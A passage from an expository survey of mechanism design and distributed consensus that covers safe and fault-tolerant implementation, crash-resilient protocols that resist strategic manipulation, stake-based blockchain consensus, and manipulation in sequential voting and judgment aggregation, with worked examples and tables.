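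The protocol in the proof adapts Maskin's. As in his, a lone dissenter gets its proposal only if, according to the others' reports, it likes the proposal no better than the agreed outcome. The proposal must also be acceptable in the state the others report. If between two and k agents dissent, the outcome is whichever of their proposals acceptable in that state was submitted with the highest number. If none of their proposals is acceptable, the agreed outcome stands.

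In Maskin's version, an agent that already had its favourite format could make any other format win. Here it can choose only among acceptable formats, which the protocol identifies from the other agents' reports. This requires a majority of agents to report truthfully, so k must be below n/2. If half the agents could deviate, the protocol could not distinguish the truthful half from the other. With three agents it can withstand one deviator, and with five it can withstand two.

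### Where punishments can be small or harmless

Gavan and Penta identify two economic settings in which a designer can meet these conditions. In the first, agents divide two goods, such as storage and computing time. Each agent cares only about its own share and always wants more of both goods. Each agent also has a type, and higher types will always give up more of one good to get a unit of the other ("single-crossing" preferences). With at least three agents, the designer can keep the outcome within any chosen distance of the target, however small, after k deviations, for any k below n/2. The target can be any function of the agents' types that stays away from the edges of the feasible set.

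Small punishments are enough because even a tiny trade can reveal an agent's type. Suppose that at her target share, Alice would give up at most 1 unit of storage per unit of computing time if her type is low, and at most 2 if it is high. Everyone, including Alice, falsely reports that her type is low. She can dissent and ask to exchange 0.015 units of storage for 0.01 units of computing time. A low type would lose by this trade, so the protocol allows it, but Alice gains because her type is high. The false consensus therefore isn't an equilibrium. If the report were true, she would have no reason to ask, and asking by mistake would hardly change the allocation. When several agents dissent, the protocol shrinks each one's adjustment so that the total stays within the limit.

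The constant-function result still applies if the permitted distance is exactly zero. A finite list of formats has no such nearby alternatives, so a designer choosing from one can't make these small adjustments.

In the second setting, the designer wants to give a single indivisible good to the agent who values it most. The agents' preferences come from *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002), which gives the example of an apartment offered as a prize. Every participant wants to win it but, if they lose, would rather it went to a homeless person than to a next-door neighbour. More precisely, an agent that doesn't get the good wants it to go to the agent who values it most, and would rather nobody got it than have it go to anyone else.

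Withholding the apartment is then a useful punishment. If everyone falsely names Bob as the most deserving, another agent can ask that nobody receive the apartment. According to the reports, this agent wants Bob to have it, so the request seems to go against the agent's own interest and the protocol grants it. The agent actually prefers an empty apartment to an undeserving winner, so it gains and the false consensus breaks down. If Bob really is the most deserving, the other agents have no reason to object. Gavan and Penta prove that, with at least three agents, the designer can safely implement the efficient choice for any k below n/2. They assume that withholding the good is always acceptable and that, for each winner, the designer could also accept at least one other recipient.

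### Fault-tolerant implementation

Eliaz had already studied protocols in which up to k agents are faulty, meaning that they act unpredictably and nobody knows who they are. The idea comes from computer science, where engineers design networks to keep working when some processors fail. A faulty agent may be confused or malicious, or may care about something the protocol doesn't offer. For example, Eliaz describes Israeli Arabs who preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but refused to vote because they wanted to punish Barak.

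Eliaz changes both the definition of equilibrium and the requirement on outcomes. In a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response no matter what up to k other agents do, as long as the rest follow their equilibrium strategies. With k = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with k = n − 1 every agent has a dominant strategy. The protocol must produce exactly the wanted outcomes in these equilibria and must still produce a wanted outcome when up to k agents deviate.

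A second-price auction shows why the requirement on outcomes is necessary. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 8 and 5. If the third bids 12 by mistake, it wins and pays 10, and the painting goes to the bidder who values it least. Bidding honestly was still optimal for the other two, but it didn't prevent this outcome.

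With at least three agents and k below n/2 − 1, Eliaz proves that a designer can implement any rule that satisfies no veto power and a condition called k-monotonicity. Tolerating even one faulty agent therefore takes at least five agents. Under k-monotonicity, a change in preferences can make the rule drop an outcome c only if, for some alternative b, at least k + 1 agents used to like c at least as much as b and at least one of them now prefers b. The protocol lets a minority overturn a consensus only if k + 1 agents dissent together, so at least one dissenter isn't faulty.

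This approach allows functions that vary with the state even when only the target is acceptable. Gavan and Penta show that this is impossible under Nash equilibrium. The results differ because the two concepts count different profiles as equilibria. All the agents telling the same lie can be a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't a fault-tolerant equilibrium, because an agent that expected k faulty agents to propose something better would want to join them.

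Eliaz acknowledges that such protocols can have unwanted Nash equilibria. He argues that agents are unlikely to play them, because each would have to know what the others predict about the faulty agents. This defence is weakest when every agent is reliable and knows the others are too, because then none has a reason to abandon the lie.

Fault tolerance doesn't solve the problem of the full domain either. Eliaz points out that dictatorial rules violate the necessary condition for every k above zero. The dictator's favourite may be everybody else's last choice, in which case no second agent prefers it to an alternative. For functions with a single target in each state, the condition also implies Maskin monotonicity. By the Muller-Satterthwaite theorem, such a function with at least three attainable outcomes on a full domain would have to be dictatorial to satisfy the condition, so none can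 satisfy it.

Neither approach is a stricter version of the other. Safe implementation always becomes harder as k rises, but fault-tolerant implementation can become easier, because fewer profiles count as equilibria and the designer has fewer bad ones to remove. Eliaz states that any rule a designer can implement in fault-tolerant equilibrium is also Nash implementable, but Gavan and Penta give a counterexample with three agents. In one state, all three agents rank first an outcome that the designer doesn't want. The protocol in the counterexample has a Nash equilibrium that produces this outcome, but it is no longer an equilibrium once one agent may be faulty. Gavan and Penta also give an example in which safe implementation is possible but fault-tolerant implementation isn't.

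The economist Shoukry kept Nash equilibrium and in 2019 published a slightly weaker version of the constant-function result. It assumes that the target is the only acceptable outcome in every state, rather than in just one. According to Gavan and Penta, Shoukry found that functions that vary with the state are possible if the designer can use payments and the agents have some preference for telling the truth. In earlier work, Shoukry had required that some agents never receive outcomes too low in their rankings. This was also impossible with rich preferences, unless the designer tolerated some unsafe equilibria.

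### Agents that randomise

The results so far assume that agents don't randomise. Chopra and colleagues (*Journal of Mathematical Economics*, 2026) extend the theory to mixed equilibria, in which agents may choose their strategies at random. The protocol may also use random draws. An equilibrium may mix several wanted outcomes, but it can't give any other outcome a positive probability. After up to k deviations, every outcome with a positive probability must be acceptable. The protocol must also work however strongly the agents feel about the outcomes, as long as their rankings stay the same.

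These changes relax comonotonicity, because the designer can now compare whole sets of wanted outcomes between states instead of single outcomes. With strict rankings, at least three agents and k below n/2, the relaxed condition and safe no-veto are together sufficient. For functions with one target per state, the relaxed condition is the same as the original, so a designer who accepts only the target in some state is still limited to a constant function. The argument about the Pareto rule also applies to mixed equilibria.

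Chopra and colleagues find a rule that is safe only when agents can randomise. The options lie on a line, and each agent likes an option less the further it is from that agent's favourite on either side. There is an odd number of agents, more than three, and their favourites all differ. The designer wants the median favourite or either of its immediate neighbours, as a concession to agents on both sides. No protocol can fully implement this rule in ordinary Nash equilibrium, but with mixed equilibria a protocol can do so safely for any k below n/2.

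The acceptable range in this example runs from the lowest favourite to the highest across all states with the same median. If the agents' favourites can be any distinct options, some of those states have a favourite at each end of the line, so the range includes every option and the guarantee rules out no outcome. The result protects against extreme outcomes only if the designer already knows that some extreme favourites can't occur.

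### Using only outcomes that are always acceptable

A designer can avoid most of this theory by building a protocol that can't produce an unacceptable outcome. If every outcome in the game form is acceptable in every state, then no harm results even if all the agents deviate. The safety requirement is trivially met, and the designer faces only the ordinary implementation problem with fewer outcomes. Software gates that block certain actions take this approach.

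For example, suppose the designer of the format agents can't accept z in some states, so the designer removes it. The agents can then choose between x and y by majority vote. Voting honestly is a dominant strategy, there is no dictator, and the outcome is acceptable whatever the agents do. But the agents can't adopt z even when all three companies rank it first and the designer would accept it. If three or more formats remained, Gibbard's theorem would apply to the choice among them.

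Removing outcomes also removes punishments. In the example of the three firms, a and b are always acceptable, and a protocol limited to them can't distinguish high demand from low. This limit leaves the authority no worse off, because any safe protocol would have to treat the two states alike.

In other cases, allowing only outcomes that are acceptable in every state is much more restrictive. Suppose three agents are competing for the apartment, and the designer would also accept one other winner in each state: agent 2 if agent 1 deserves it, agent 3 if agent 2 does, and agent 1 if agent 3 does. Withholding the apartment is always acceptable, but each agent is an unacceptable winner in some state. A protocol limited to always-acceptable outcomes would therefore never give the apartment to anyone. Gavan and Penta's protocol gives it to the most deserving agent, and the outcome stays acceptable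 if one agent deviates.

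## Consensus protocols among self-interested machines

In the computer networks that inspired Eliaz, machines often have to agree without a trusted party to collect their votes. In a consensus protocol, each machine proposes a value, and the machines exchange messages for several rounds. Every machine still running must then adopt the same value, which must be one that some machine proposed. Engineers have long known how to achieve this when some machines crash. It is harder when the machines' owners also care which value the machines adopt, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies if there are three or more values.

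### How to profit from a crash

Bei, Chen and Zhang (2012), in *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations*, start from a standard protocol that one selfish agent can exploit. Suppose three agents propose the data formats x, y and z, and each prefers its own. In each of two rounds, every agent sends the others all the proposals it has seen. At the end, each agent adopts the alphabetically first format it knows of, so all three adopt x if none of them crashes.

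An agent may crash after sending only some of its messages. Suppose agent 1 crashes in round 1 after sending x to agent 2 but not to agent 3. An honest agent 2 would pass x on in round 2, and both survivors would adopt it. But agent 2 can leave x out of its message. If it then receives nothing from agent 1, and agent 3's message doesn't include x, agent 2 knows that agent 3 has never seen x. Agent 2 can safely adopt y, because agent 3 has seen only y and z and will adopt y too. In every other case agent 2 follows the protocol, so this deviation never breaks consensus.

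If two agents withhold a value at the same time, they can break consensus. Suppose agent 3 also prefers y to x, and agent 1 crashes in round 2 after sending its message to agent 2 only. Agents 2 and 3 both know x but withhold it from each other. Agent 2 has heard from agent 1 again, so it adopts x. Agent 3 has heard nothing more about x, concludes that agent 2 never received it, and adopts y.

Agent 3 can sometimes catch agent 2 cheating. If agent 1 is still sending messages in round 2, it must have sent x to everyone in round 1, so agent 3 can tell that agent 2 left x out. But agent 2 could instead pretend to crash by sending nothing in round 2, which looks like a real crash. Protocols for Byzantine faults, in which a machine may behave arbitrarily, don't solve the problem either. They guarantee that the agents agree, but agent 2's cheating changes the result they agree on.

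### A dictator for every crash pattern

Bei and colleagues define a kind of equilibrium for this setting. Each agent ranks the values strictly and proposes its favourite. A crash pattern specifies which agents crash, when, and which of their last messages get through. An agent that crashes gets a payoff of 0, and one that survives gets a positive payoff that increases with how highly it ranks the chosen value. If consensus fails, the payoff is minus infinity.

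A group of colluders can manipulate a protocol if it has a joint deviation that meets two conditions:

1. The agents still reach consensus under every crash pattern with at most f crashes, whatever their rankings.
2. For at least one crash pattern and one combination of rankings in which the colluders share a favourite, some colluder does better than by following the protocol.

A protocol is (c, f)-resilient if it achieves consensus despite up to f crashes and no group of up to c agents can manipulate it. When c is 1, the second condition requires the protocol to be an ex post equilibrium that holds for every crash pattern as well as every combination of rankings.

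The paper's first theorem is that with three or more values, any such protocol with c ≥ 1 has a dictator under each crash pattern. Once the crash pattern is fixed, the result depends only on the agents' rankings, so the protocol defines a social choice function. This function must be strategy-proof because the protocol is an ex post equilibrium. An agent that acts on a false ranking can't break consensus, since the protocol works for all rankings, so if it could get a value it preferred this way, it would have a reason to deviate. Every value can win, because when all the agents have the same favourite, it is the only value anyone proposes. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then implies that there is a dictator.

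The proof assumes that a false proposal is valid if it wins, although Bei and colleagues define a valid result as some agent's true favourite. It also assumes that a crashed agent still cares who wins, although its payoff is 0 whatever the result. The second assumption makes no difference when no agent crashes.

This dictator need not be the same agent under every crash pattern. If the dictator of the crash-free pattern crashes before sending anything, nobody else knows its favourite, so another agent must take its place. A trusted mediator could choose the dictator by collecting the proposals and adopting the one from the lowest-numbered agent it hears from. Agent 1 would then be the dictator unless it crashed before the mediator heard from it, then agent 2 would be, and so on.

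Without a mediator, the agents have to work out among themselves which of them have crashed, and they can lie about it. No agent gains by lying about its ranking when the dictator is fixed, but an agent may gain by changing who the dictator is.

### Why deviators must not risk consensus

The first condition, that a deviation must never break consensus, makes the positive results possible. Bei and colleagues prove that, without it, no protocol can withstand even one selfish agent and one crash.

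Let agent d be the dictator when nobody crashes. If d crashes after everyone has decided, it is still the dictator. If d crashes before sending anything, another agent is the dictator. We can get from the late crash to the early one by deleting d's messages one at a time, starting with the last. At some point, deleting a single message, say from d to agent j, changes the dictator from d to another agent.

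Agent j can cause the same change by pretending it never received that message. It gains whenever it prefers the new dictator's favourite to d's. So every protocol has a crash pattern and a combination of rankings under which some agent does better by cheating.

The first condition blocks this because agent j can't be sure that d has crashed. If d is still running, it will send messages in the next round, and the other agents will notice that j's report is false. They can then adopt a special value that nobody proposed, which breaks consensus. Under the definition, agent j may not take this risk, however small it is.

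Bei and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a failure of consensus can bring down a whole system, for example by leaving servers with conflicting copies of their data. Agents facing such losses will avoid any risk of failure but take every safe opportunity to gain. If the loss is large but finite, though, an agent may accept a small enough risk, and the proof no longer applies.

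The second condition requires colluders to have the same favourite. Without it, no protocol would be resilient to two colluders, because the dictator could propose the favourite of a partner with different preferences, and the partner would gain. Disregarding deviations that hurt a colluder doesn't help if one crash is possible. The dictator may crash just after the decision, in which case its payoff is 0 either way and only the partner's payoff changes. Bei and colleagues argue that colluders usually have a common goal, but a bribed dictator need not share the briber's goal.

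### Protocols that withstand collusion

Within these limits, Bei and colleagues construct a protocol that withstands two colluders and up to n − 2 crashes among n agents. Agent 1 starts as dictator and sends its preferred value to everyone. In every round, the agents exchange records of which earlier messages arrived. If the dictator crashes and the survivors can tell from these records that some agent missed the announcement, the lowest-numbered such agent becomes the next dictator. If no survivor can ever find such an agent, the survivors adopt the old dictator's value. Choosing the successor from the agents that missed the message gives those agents less reason to pretend they received it.

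Each agent also checks whether the messages it has received are consistent with every agent being honest and at most f of them crashing. If they are not, it adopts the special value and consensus fails. A cheater that pretends to crash therefore risks making consensus fail, because f other agents may really crash and the survivors would then count f + 1 crashes.

This count doesn't help if up to n − 1 agents can crash, so the dictator instead splits its favourite value into two parts and sends them in successive rounds. The agents stop sending messages to anyone they believe has crashed, so a cheater that pretends to crash may miss the second part and not know which value to adopt. This version takes at most 3f′ + 2 rounds to decide when f′ agents actually crash, compared with f + 1 for a standard protocol without selfish agents.

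Three colluding agents can defeat the protocol. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 4 collude, and agent 1 crashes just before sending agent 2 the second part of its value. Agent 2 claims to have received it, which is safe only because agent 2 already knows agent 1's favourite, and then crashes as well. Agent 1's favourite wins instead of agent 3's, which benefits agent 4.

To withstand n − 1 colluders, Bei and colleagues have agents attach a random number to every message. An agent that claims to have heard from agent q must quote random numbers that other agents sent to q in the previous round. A cheater that never received q's message is very unlikely to guess those numbers.

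As in fault-tolerant implementation, preparing for more failures can make the protocol easier to sustain. With five agents, the randomised protocol designed for four crashes withstands three colluders if four crashes are possible, but not if everyone knows there will be at most two. Suppose agents 2, 4 and 5 collude and agent 1 has crashed. With a limit of two crashes, agent 2 can pretend to crash because at most one of its partners can still fail, and the other will tell it the result. If four crashes are possible, both partners may fail, and agent 2 could be left without a value to adopt.

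### When colluders can compare notes

These protocols work only because colluders can't talk privately between rounds. Bei and colleagues prove that if colluders can do so, no protocol for three or more agents tolerates two colluders and one crash.

The proof again removes the crash-free dictator's messages one at a time until removing one more would change the dictator. Suppose agent 1 is the dictator and sent only one message in its last round, to agent 2. If losing that message would make agent 3 the dictator, agents 1 and 2 could collude by having agent 2 claim to have received the message whenever it failed to arrive, and their shared favourite would win. Agent 2 must therefore be the one who becomes dictator when the message is lost.

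But then agents 2 and 3 can collude. After the round, they tell each other which messages they received and learn that agent 2 heard from agent 1 while agent 3 didn't, which proves that agent 1 has crashed. Agent 2 can now safely deny having received the message and become dictator. The private conversation removes the uncertainty that deterred agent j in the earlier argument. A similar argument covers the case where agent 1 sent several messages in its last round.

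### Why a faulty dictator rules out (k,t)-robustness

A designer may want protection from agents that behave arbitrarily as well as agents that crash. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) combines two requirements. Let σ be the intended profile, τ any deviation and uᵢ agent i's expected payoff, given what it or its coalition knows.

The profile is t-immune if no set T of up to t agents can harm anyone outside it:

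uᵢ(τ_T, σ₋T) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every agent i outside T.

It is (k,t)-robust if, in addition, no separate group K of up to k agents can gain by deviating jointly, whatever T does. K gains if every member gets more than it would by following σ while T deviates. The members of K and T may talk privately and pool what they know about their preferences. A (1,0)-robust equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

Consensus protocols cannot satisfy t-immunity when there are three or more possible values. Bei and colleagues argue that their theorem applies here too, so the protocol must have a dictator. If the dictator is one of the t faulty agents, it can name a value that another agent ranks last, leaving that agent worse off. This violates t-immunity even if a trusted mediator runs the protocol. (c, f)-resilience doesn't have this problem, because it allows a crash to change the winning value as long as the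 surviving agents agree.

Limiting the choice to two values doesn't solve the problem, even though majority voting between them has no dictator. If one honest agent wants x, another wants y and the third agent is faulty, the faulty agent's vote decides the result, so it can always hurt one of the honest agents.

Abraham and colleagues also show that if a game has a (k,t)-robust equilibrium with a mediator, n agents can achieve the same result without one by exchanging messages, provided n > 3(k + t). *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) shows that the exact threshold is n > 4(k + t) when messages can take arbitrarily long. With one colluder and one faulty agent, the first case requires at least seven agents and the second at least nine. Neither result helps when the agents disagree about which value should win, because then no robust equilibrium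 exists even with a mediator.

### Choosing the dictator at random

Halpern and Vilaça (2020), in *Rational Consensus*, consider it unreasonable to assume that selfish agents never risk failing to reach consensus. In their model, an agent likes consensus on its own value best, consensus on another value less, and no consensus least, but all three payoffs are finite. They also require fairness, meaning that if m of the n agents propose a value and don't crash, that value must win with probability at least m/n.

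They first prove that no fair protocol is an ex post equilibrium if even one agent can crash. Suppose agent i proposes 1 and everyone else proposes 0. If nobody crashes, fairness gives 1 some chance of winning. If agent i crashes before sending anything, 0 must win. If we remove agent i's messages one at a time, we eventually reach a message whose loss makes 0 certain to win. Its recipient prefers 0 and so gains by pretending that the message never arrived. The argument needs only two values, so it doesn't depend on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

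Halpern and Vilaça therefore assume a probability distribution over crash patterns and proposals. As in a Bayesian equilibrium, they require only that each agent's strategy be best on average over that distribution.

In the simplest version of the protocol, all agents broadcast their values along with random numbers and forward what they receive. After f + 1 rounds, they use the sum of the random numbers to pick one agent from those whose messages got through, and they adopt its value. If the messages are inconsistent or too many agents seem to have crashed, there is no consensus.

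An agent can sometimes gain by pretending to crash after the first round. Suppose there are five agents, up to three can crash, and agent 2 crashed after reaching only agent 1. If agent 1 now goes silent, agent 2's value drops out of the draw but agent 1's stays in, and its chance of winning rises from 1/5 to 1/4. Suppose also that only agent 1 wants its value to win, and that its payoff is 1 if that value wins, 0 if another does and −10 if there is no consensus. Going silent raises its expected payoff if this kind of opportunity is more than 220 times as likely as three other agents crashing, which would expose the pretence.

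The full protocol makes three changes:

1. The agents draw only from those that still seem to be running in the first round without a new crash. An agent that pretends to crash therefore usually removes its own value from the draw.
2. Each agent hides its random numbers until the last round. It represents each number as the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and gives every other agent one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the number, but two are enough to reconstruct it.
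3. Agents attach random tags to their messages, so that an agent claiming to have received one can be asked to prove it.

Suppose five agents are not known to have crashed and two of them, including agent 1, want the same value. If agent 1 follows the protocol, that value wins with probability 2/5. If agent 1 goes silent, it drops out of the draw and the probability falls to 1/4. Going silent can also hide another agent's crash and so change which round counts as the first without a new crash. The assumptions keep the probability of this to at most 1/5. Even if agent 1's preferred value were certain to win in that case, its overall probability of winning would be at most 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 2/5, no better than if agent 1 had followed the protocol.

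Halpern and Vilaça prove that this protocol is a Nash equilibrium if f + 1 < n, every agent is equally likely to fail in any given way, and news is likely to reach a surviving agent even if one agent suppresses it. With a slight modification, carrying out the threat of no consensus is also a best response if the agent believes that whoever deviated has already abandoned consensus. Given that belief, the agent loses nothing by carrying out the threat.

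The protocol chooses a dictator by lottery, as Gibbard's later theorem on voting with chance would suggest. Halpern and Vilaça also point out that Bei and colleagues' dictator theorem holds only for protocols without randomness. They haven't checked which of the later results still hold, including the impossibility result for randomised protocols with private conversations.

The equilibrium covers machines that crash but not machines that behave arbitrarily, and it requires messages to arrive on time. The assumption of equal failure rates suits identical computers but not a network with one notoriously unreliable machine. The proof considers only one deviator. Halpern and Vilaça say a variant works for coalitions, but a large coalition can suppress news much more easily than a single agent can. *Rational Uniform Consensus with General Omission Failures* (2022) extends the approach to machines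 that may lose messages without stopping, provided that n > 2t + 1, where n is the number of machines and t is the number that can fail.

### One honest agent against everyone else

In *Consensus in Equilibrium* (2019), Afek, Harel and colleagues assume that no agent crashes but let all the agents except one collude. Each agent receives an input, and the agreed value must be one of the inputs. They prove that a protocol can withstand such a coalition only if there are two possible values, the number of agents is odd, and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

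The colluders can claim any inputs, so in equilibrium the probability that 1 wins must be the same whatever they claim. Otherwise they would make the claim that suited them best. If they all claim 0 and the honest agent has 0, then 0 must win. That case has probability one half, so if the honest agent has 1, then 1 must win. Extending this argument shows that 1 wins exactly when an odd number of agents have it.

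This rule has no dictator, since any agent can reverse the result by changing its input. But the result can differ from what most agents have. If two of three agents have 1 and the third has 0, the result is 0. With an even number of agents the rule fails, because the result would be 0 even when every agent has 1. With three or more values, no protocol withstands a coalition of this size.

### Stakes and penalties

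Recent work often changes the agents' payoffs instead of taking their preferences as given. In a blockchain, machines have to agree on the next block of transactions. Attackers may try to spend the same coins twice by making honest machines accept conflicting blocks. Classical protocols for networks with unpredictable delays need more than two thirds of the machines to be honest.

One approach pays selfish participants to betray an attack. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (2024) shows that an earlier protocol of this kind has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the selfish participants join the attack and the honest ones end up disagreeing. For two other kinds of selfish participant, the paper proves that consensus is impossible once selfish and Byzantine participants together exceed a third of the total.

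*STAKE* (Naderi and Gramoli, 2026) requires every participant to deposit coins that it loses if others prove it cheated. Selfish participants can pretend to join an attack, collect contradictory messages signed by the attackers, and submit them as encrypted evidence, so the attackers can't tell who has betrayed them until it is too late. The betrayers then share the attackers' deposits.

With 100 participants, the protocol needs only 34 to be honest, provided that at most 33 are Byzantine and the deposits are large enough compared with the coins the participants can spend. If the other 66 all join an attack, 17 randomly chosen betrayers are enough to alert every honest participant. Naderi and Gramoli call the result a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, though participants may still gain slightly by deviating. The faulty-dictator argument doesn't rule it out, because these participants care about coins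 and not about which honest block wins. However, Naderi and Gramoli's condition compares the case where all the selfish participants in a coalition attack with the case where they all betray it. Even if betraying together is better for them, it may not be the only equilibrium, as in the stag hunt.

Penalties can also keep agents approximately honest when their reports can be checked later. In *Beyond Byzantine* (2026), an agent gains by exaggerating its report but is penalized by λ times the squared distance between the report and a noisy later measurement. If each extra unit of exaggeration is worth b, the agent exaggerates by b/(2λ). For example, if b is 10 and the designer can tolerate an error of 0.5, then λ must be at least 10. The method works only if the agent can't influence the later measurement.

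### Agents that fail to agree without any conflict

All these equilibria assume that agents can carry out the protocol. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested groups of language-model agents that had to agree on a number and had no preference about which. The groups often failed even when every agent was honest, and larger groups did worse. Most failures occurred because the agents ran out of time or stopped converging, and few because an agent corrupted the result.

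*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) finds such failures even when at most B of at least 3B + 1 agents are Byzantine, a condition under which classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists. Passing the agents' messages through a classical consensus filter restored agreement in networks where every agent could communicate with every other. The filter compensates for agents that are bad at reaching agreement, but an agent that prefers a particular value could still try to influence which value they agree on.

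## Combining several agents or votes into one decision

A decision made through a series of votes can be unsafe even if each vote is safe. A majority vote between two formats gives every agent a dominant strategy and has no dictator, and a series of such votes can choose among three formats. But Gibbard's theorem applies to the series as a whole, so dividing a decision this way doesn't avoid the theorem.

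### Two safe votes in a row

Suppose the three companies vote on x against y, and then on the winner against z. The table shows each agent's honest vote in every possible contest.

| Agent | Ranking | x or y | x or z | y or z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x > y > z | x | x | y |
| 2 | y > z > x | y | z | y |
| 3 | z > x > y | x | z | z |
| Majority | | x | z | y |

If everyone votes honestly, x beats y and then loses to z, agent 1's last choice. If agent 1 votes for y in the first round instead, y wins that round and then beats z, so agent 1 gets its second choice.

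If x wins the first round, the final outcome is z, and if y wins, the final outcome is y. Agent 1 prefers y to z, so it has reason to vote for y in the first round, though it would have none in a vote between x and y alone.

This kind of manipulation can also happen without a cycle like the one in the table, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Suppose the rankings are z > x > y, x > z > y and y > x > z. If everyone votes honestly, x wins, and it would beat either of the other formats in a two-way vote. But agent 1 can vote for y in the first round to eliminate x. Its favourite, z, then beats y. Some agent can gain by voting dishonestly in 24 of the 216 combinations of rankings, compared with 36 under the original format vote.

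The two rounds form a single game form with three attainable outcomes. It has no dictator, because any two agents can outvote the third. By Gibbard's theorem, some agent must therefore lack a dominant strategy for some ranking, whatever the order of the votes. With the rankings in the table, honest voting always selects the format that enters last, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner.

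The same difficulty arises when agents divide items of several types, one type at a time. *Sequential Mechanisms for Multi-type Resource Allocation* (2021) shows that a sequence of strategy-proof mechanisms, one per type, may not be strategy-proof overall, even when every agent has lexicographic preferences. An agent with such preferences compares bundles by the type it cares about most and considers other types only to break ties. The sequence is strategy-proof if preferences are also separable, meaning that what an agent wants of one type doesn't depend on what it gets of the others.

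### Separate votes on separate questions

Separable preferences also allow votes to be combined safely without a dictator. Suppose the companies have settled on a format and now hold separate majority votes on whether to add encryption and compression. The four possible outcomes are neither feature, encryption only, compression only, and both.

A company's preferences are separable if adding a feature to any set improves the set exactly when the feature is in the company's favourite set. Of the 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes, eight are separable. If a company with a separable ranking wants encryption, it is better off with encryption whether or not the format also has compression. Its vote on encryption affects only encryption, so voting honestly on both questions is a dominant strategy. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes that complete information about the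 others doesn't create an opportunity to manipulate such a vote.

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, identified all the rules that work this way. For each feature, the designer lists the groups of voters whose support is enough to adopt it. If a group is on the list, every larger group that contains it must be too. The lists can differ between features, so encryption might require company 1 and at least one other, while any company could add compression by itself. Barberà and colleagues proved that when all separable preferences are possible, these are the only strategy-proof rules under which every set of features can win. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) adds that if the rule must also treat all voters alike, it has to set a quota of votes for each feature.

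The earlier proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also fails when preferences are separable. It used rankings that aren't separable to show that an agent's option set can't contain exactly two outcomes. But if a feature is adopted only when both agents support it, and agent 1 supports only encryption, agent 2 can choose only between encryption and no features.

Without separability, the guarantee can fail. Suppose encryption and compression slow the software down when used together, and company 1 ranks encryption only first, then compression only, then neither, then both. Company 2 votes for both features and company 3 votes for compression only. Compression therefore passes whatever company 1 does, and company 1 has the deciding vote on encryption. If it votes honestly for encryption, it gets both features, its last choice, so it does better by voting against encryption and getting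 compression only, its second choice.

### When the answers are linked

Questions can also be logically linked. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) considers a university committee that should grant tenure if and only if a candidate is good at both teaching and research.

| Member | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Grant tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
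| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for tenure and rejects tenure. The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on teaching and research and deriving the decision from the results, which gives the candidate tenure. But if member 3 cares only about the decision, they can block tenure by voting against the candidate's research, despite thinking it good. Member 2 can do the same by voting against the teaching.

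Voting only on tenure removes this incentive but leaves the committee without a collective view on teaching or research. Dietrich and List show that both methods lead to the same decision in equilibrium when all members care only about that decision. In this example, the committee rejects the candidate under either method. Voting on the reasons is strategy-proof if each member instead wants the committee's views on the reasons to match their own.

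Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a member can ever change the group's answer to a question to match their own by misreporting their judgments. They prove that a rule that accepts all consistent judgments is not manipulable if and only if the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and an extra yes never turns the group's yes into a no.

When questions are as closely linked as those about tenure, only a dictatorship meets these conditions, gives consistent answers to every question, and allows each answer to go either way. The result resembles the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem but concerns opportunities to manipulate, which an agent may have no reason to use. For example, an oil company owner may believe that carbon emissions cause warming but not want a committee that sets carbon taxes to agree.

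A group can avoid the impossibility result by leaving some questions unanswered. If it accepts a statement only when a large enough majority supports it, its judgments are always consistent, and no member can manipulate them. The tenure committee would need unanimity, though, so it would reach no view on teaching, research or tenure. Ordinary majority voting also works if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand to one side of those who say no.

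The problem also affects numerical estimates. In Dietrich and List (2026), *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two.

| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
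| Expert 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Median | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |

No expert can move a median towards their own estimate by exaggerating. But the three medians are inconsistent, because the median output per worker (€106,000) times the median number of workers (26 million) is €2,756 billion, which differs from the median GDP estimate. If the panel used that product as its GDP estimate, Expert 1, who thinks GDP is higher, could raise it to €2,862 billion by reporting 27 million workers instead of 25 million.

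The 2026 paper proves that a similar conflict arises whenever a constraint links three or more variables in this way. No rule can be immune to manipulation while also accepting every consistent set of estimates, always giving a consistent result, treating the experts equally and remaining neutral when they split between two sets of estimates. The paper notes that such problems also arise when the inputs of several AI agents are combined.

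### Elected dictatorships

A designer who can't prevent manipulation may still want one identifiable agent to be responsible for each outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures in which agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse if at least two agents are responsible for the same outcome.

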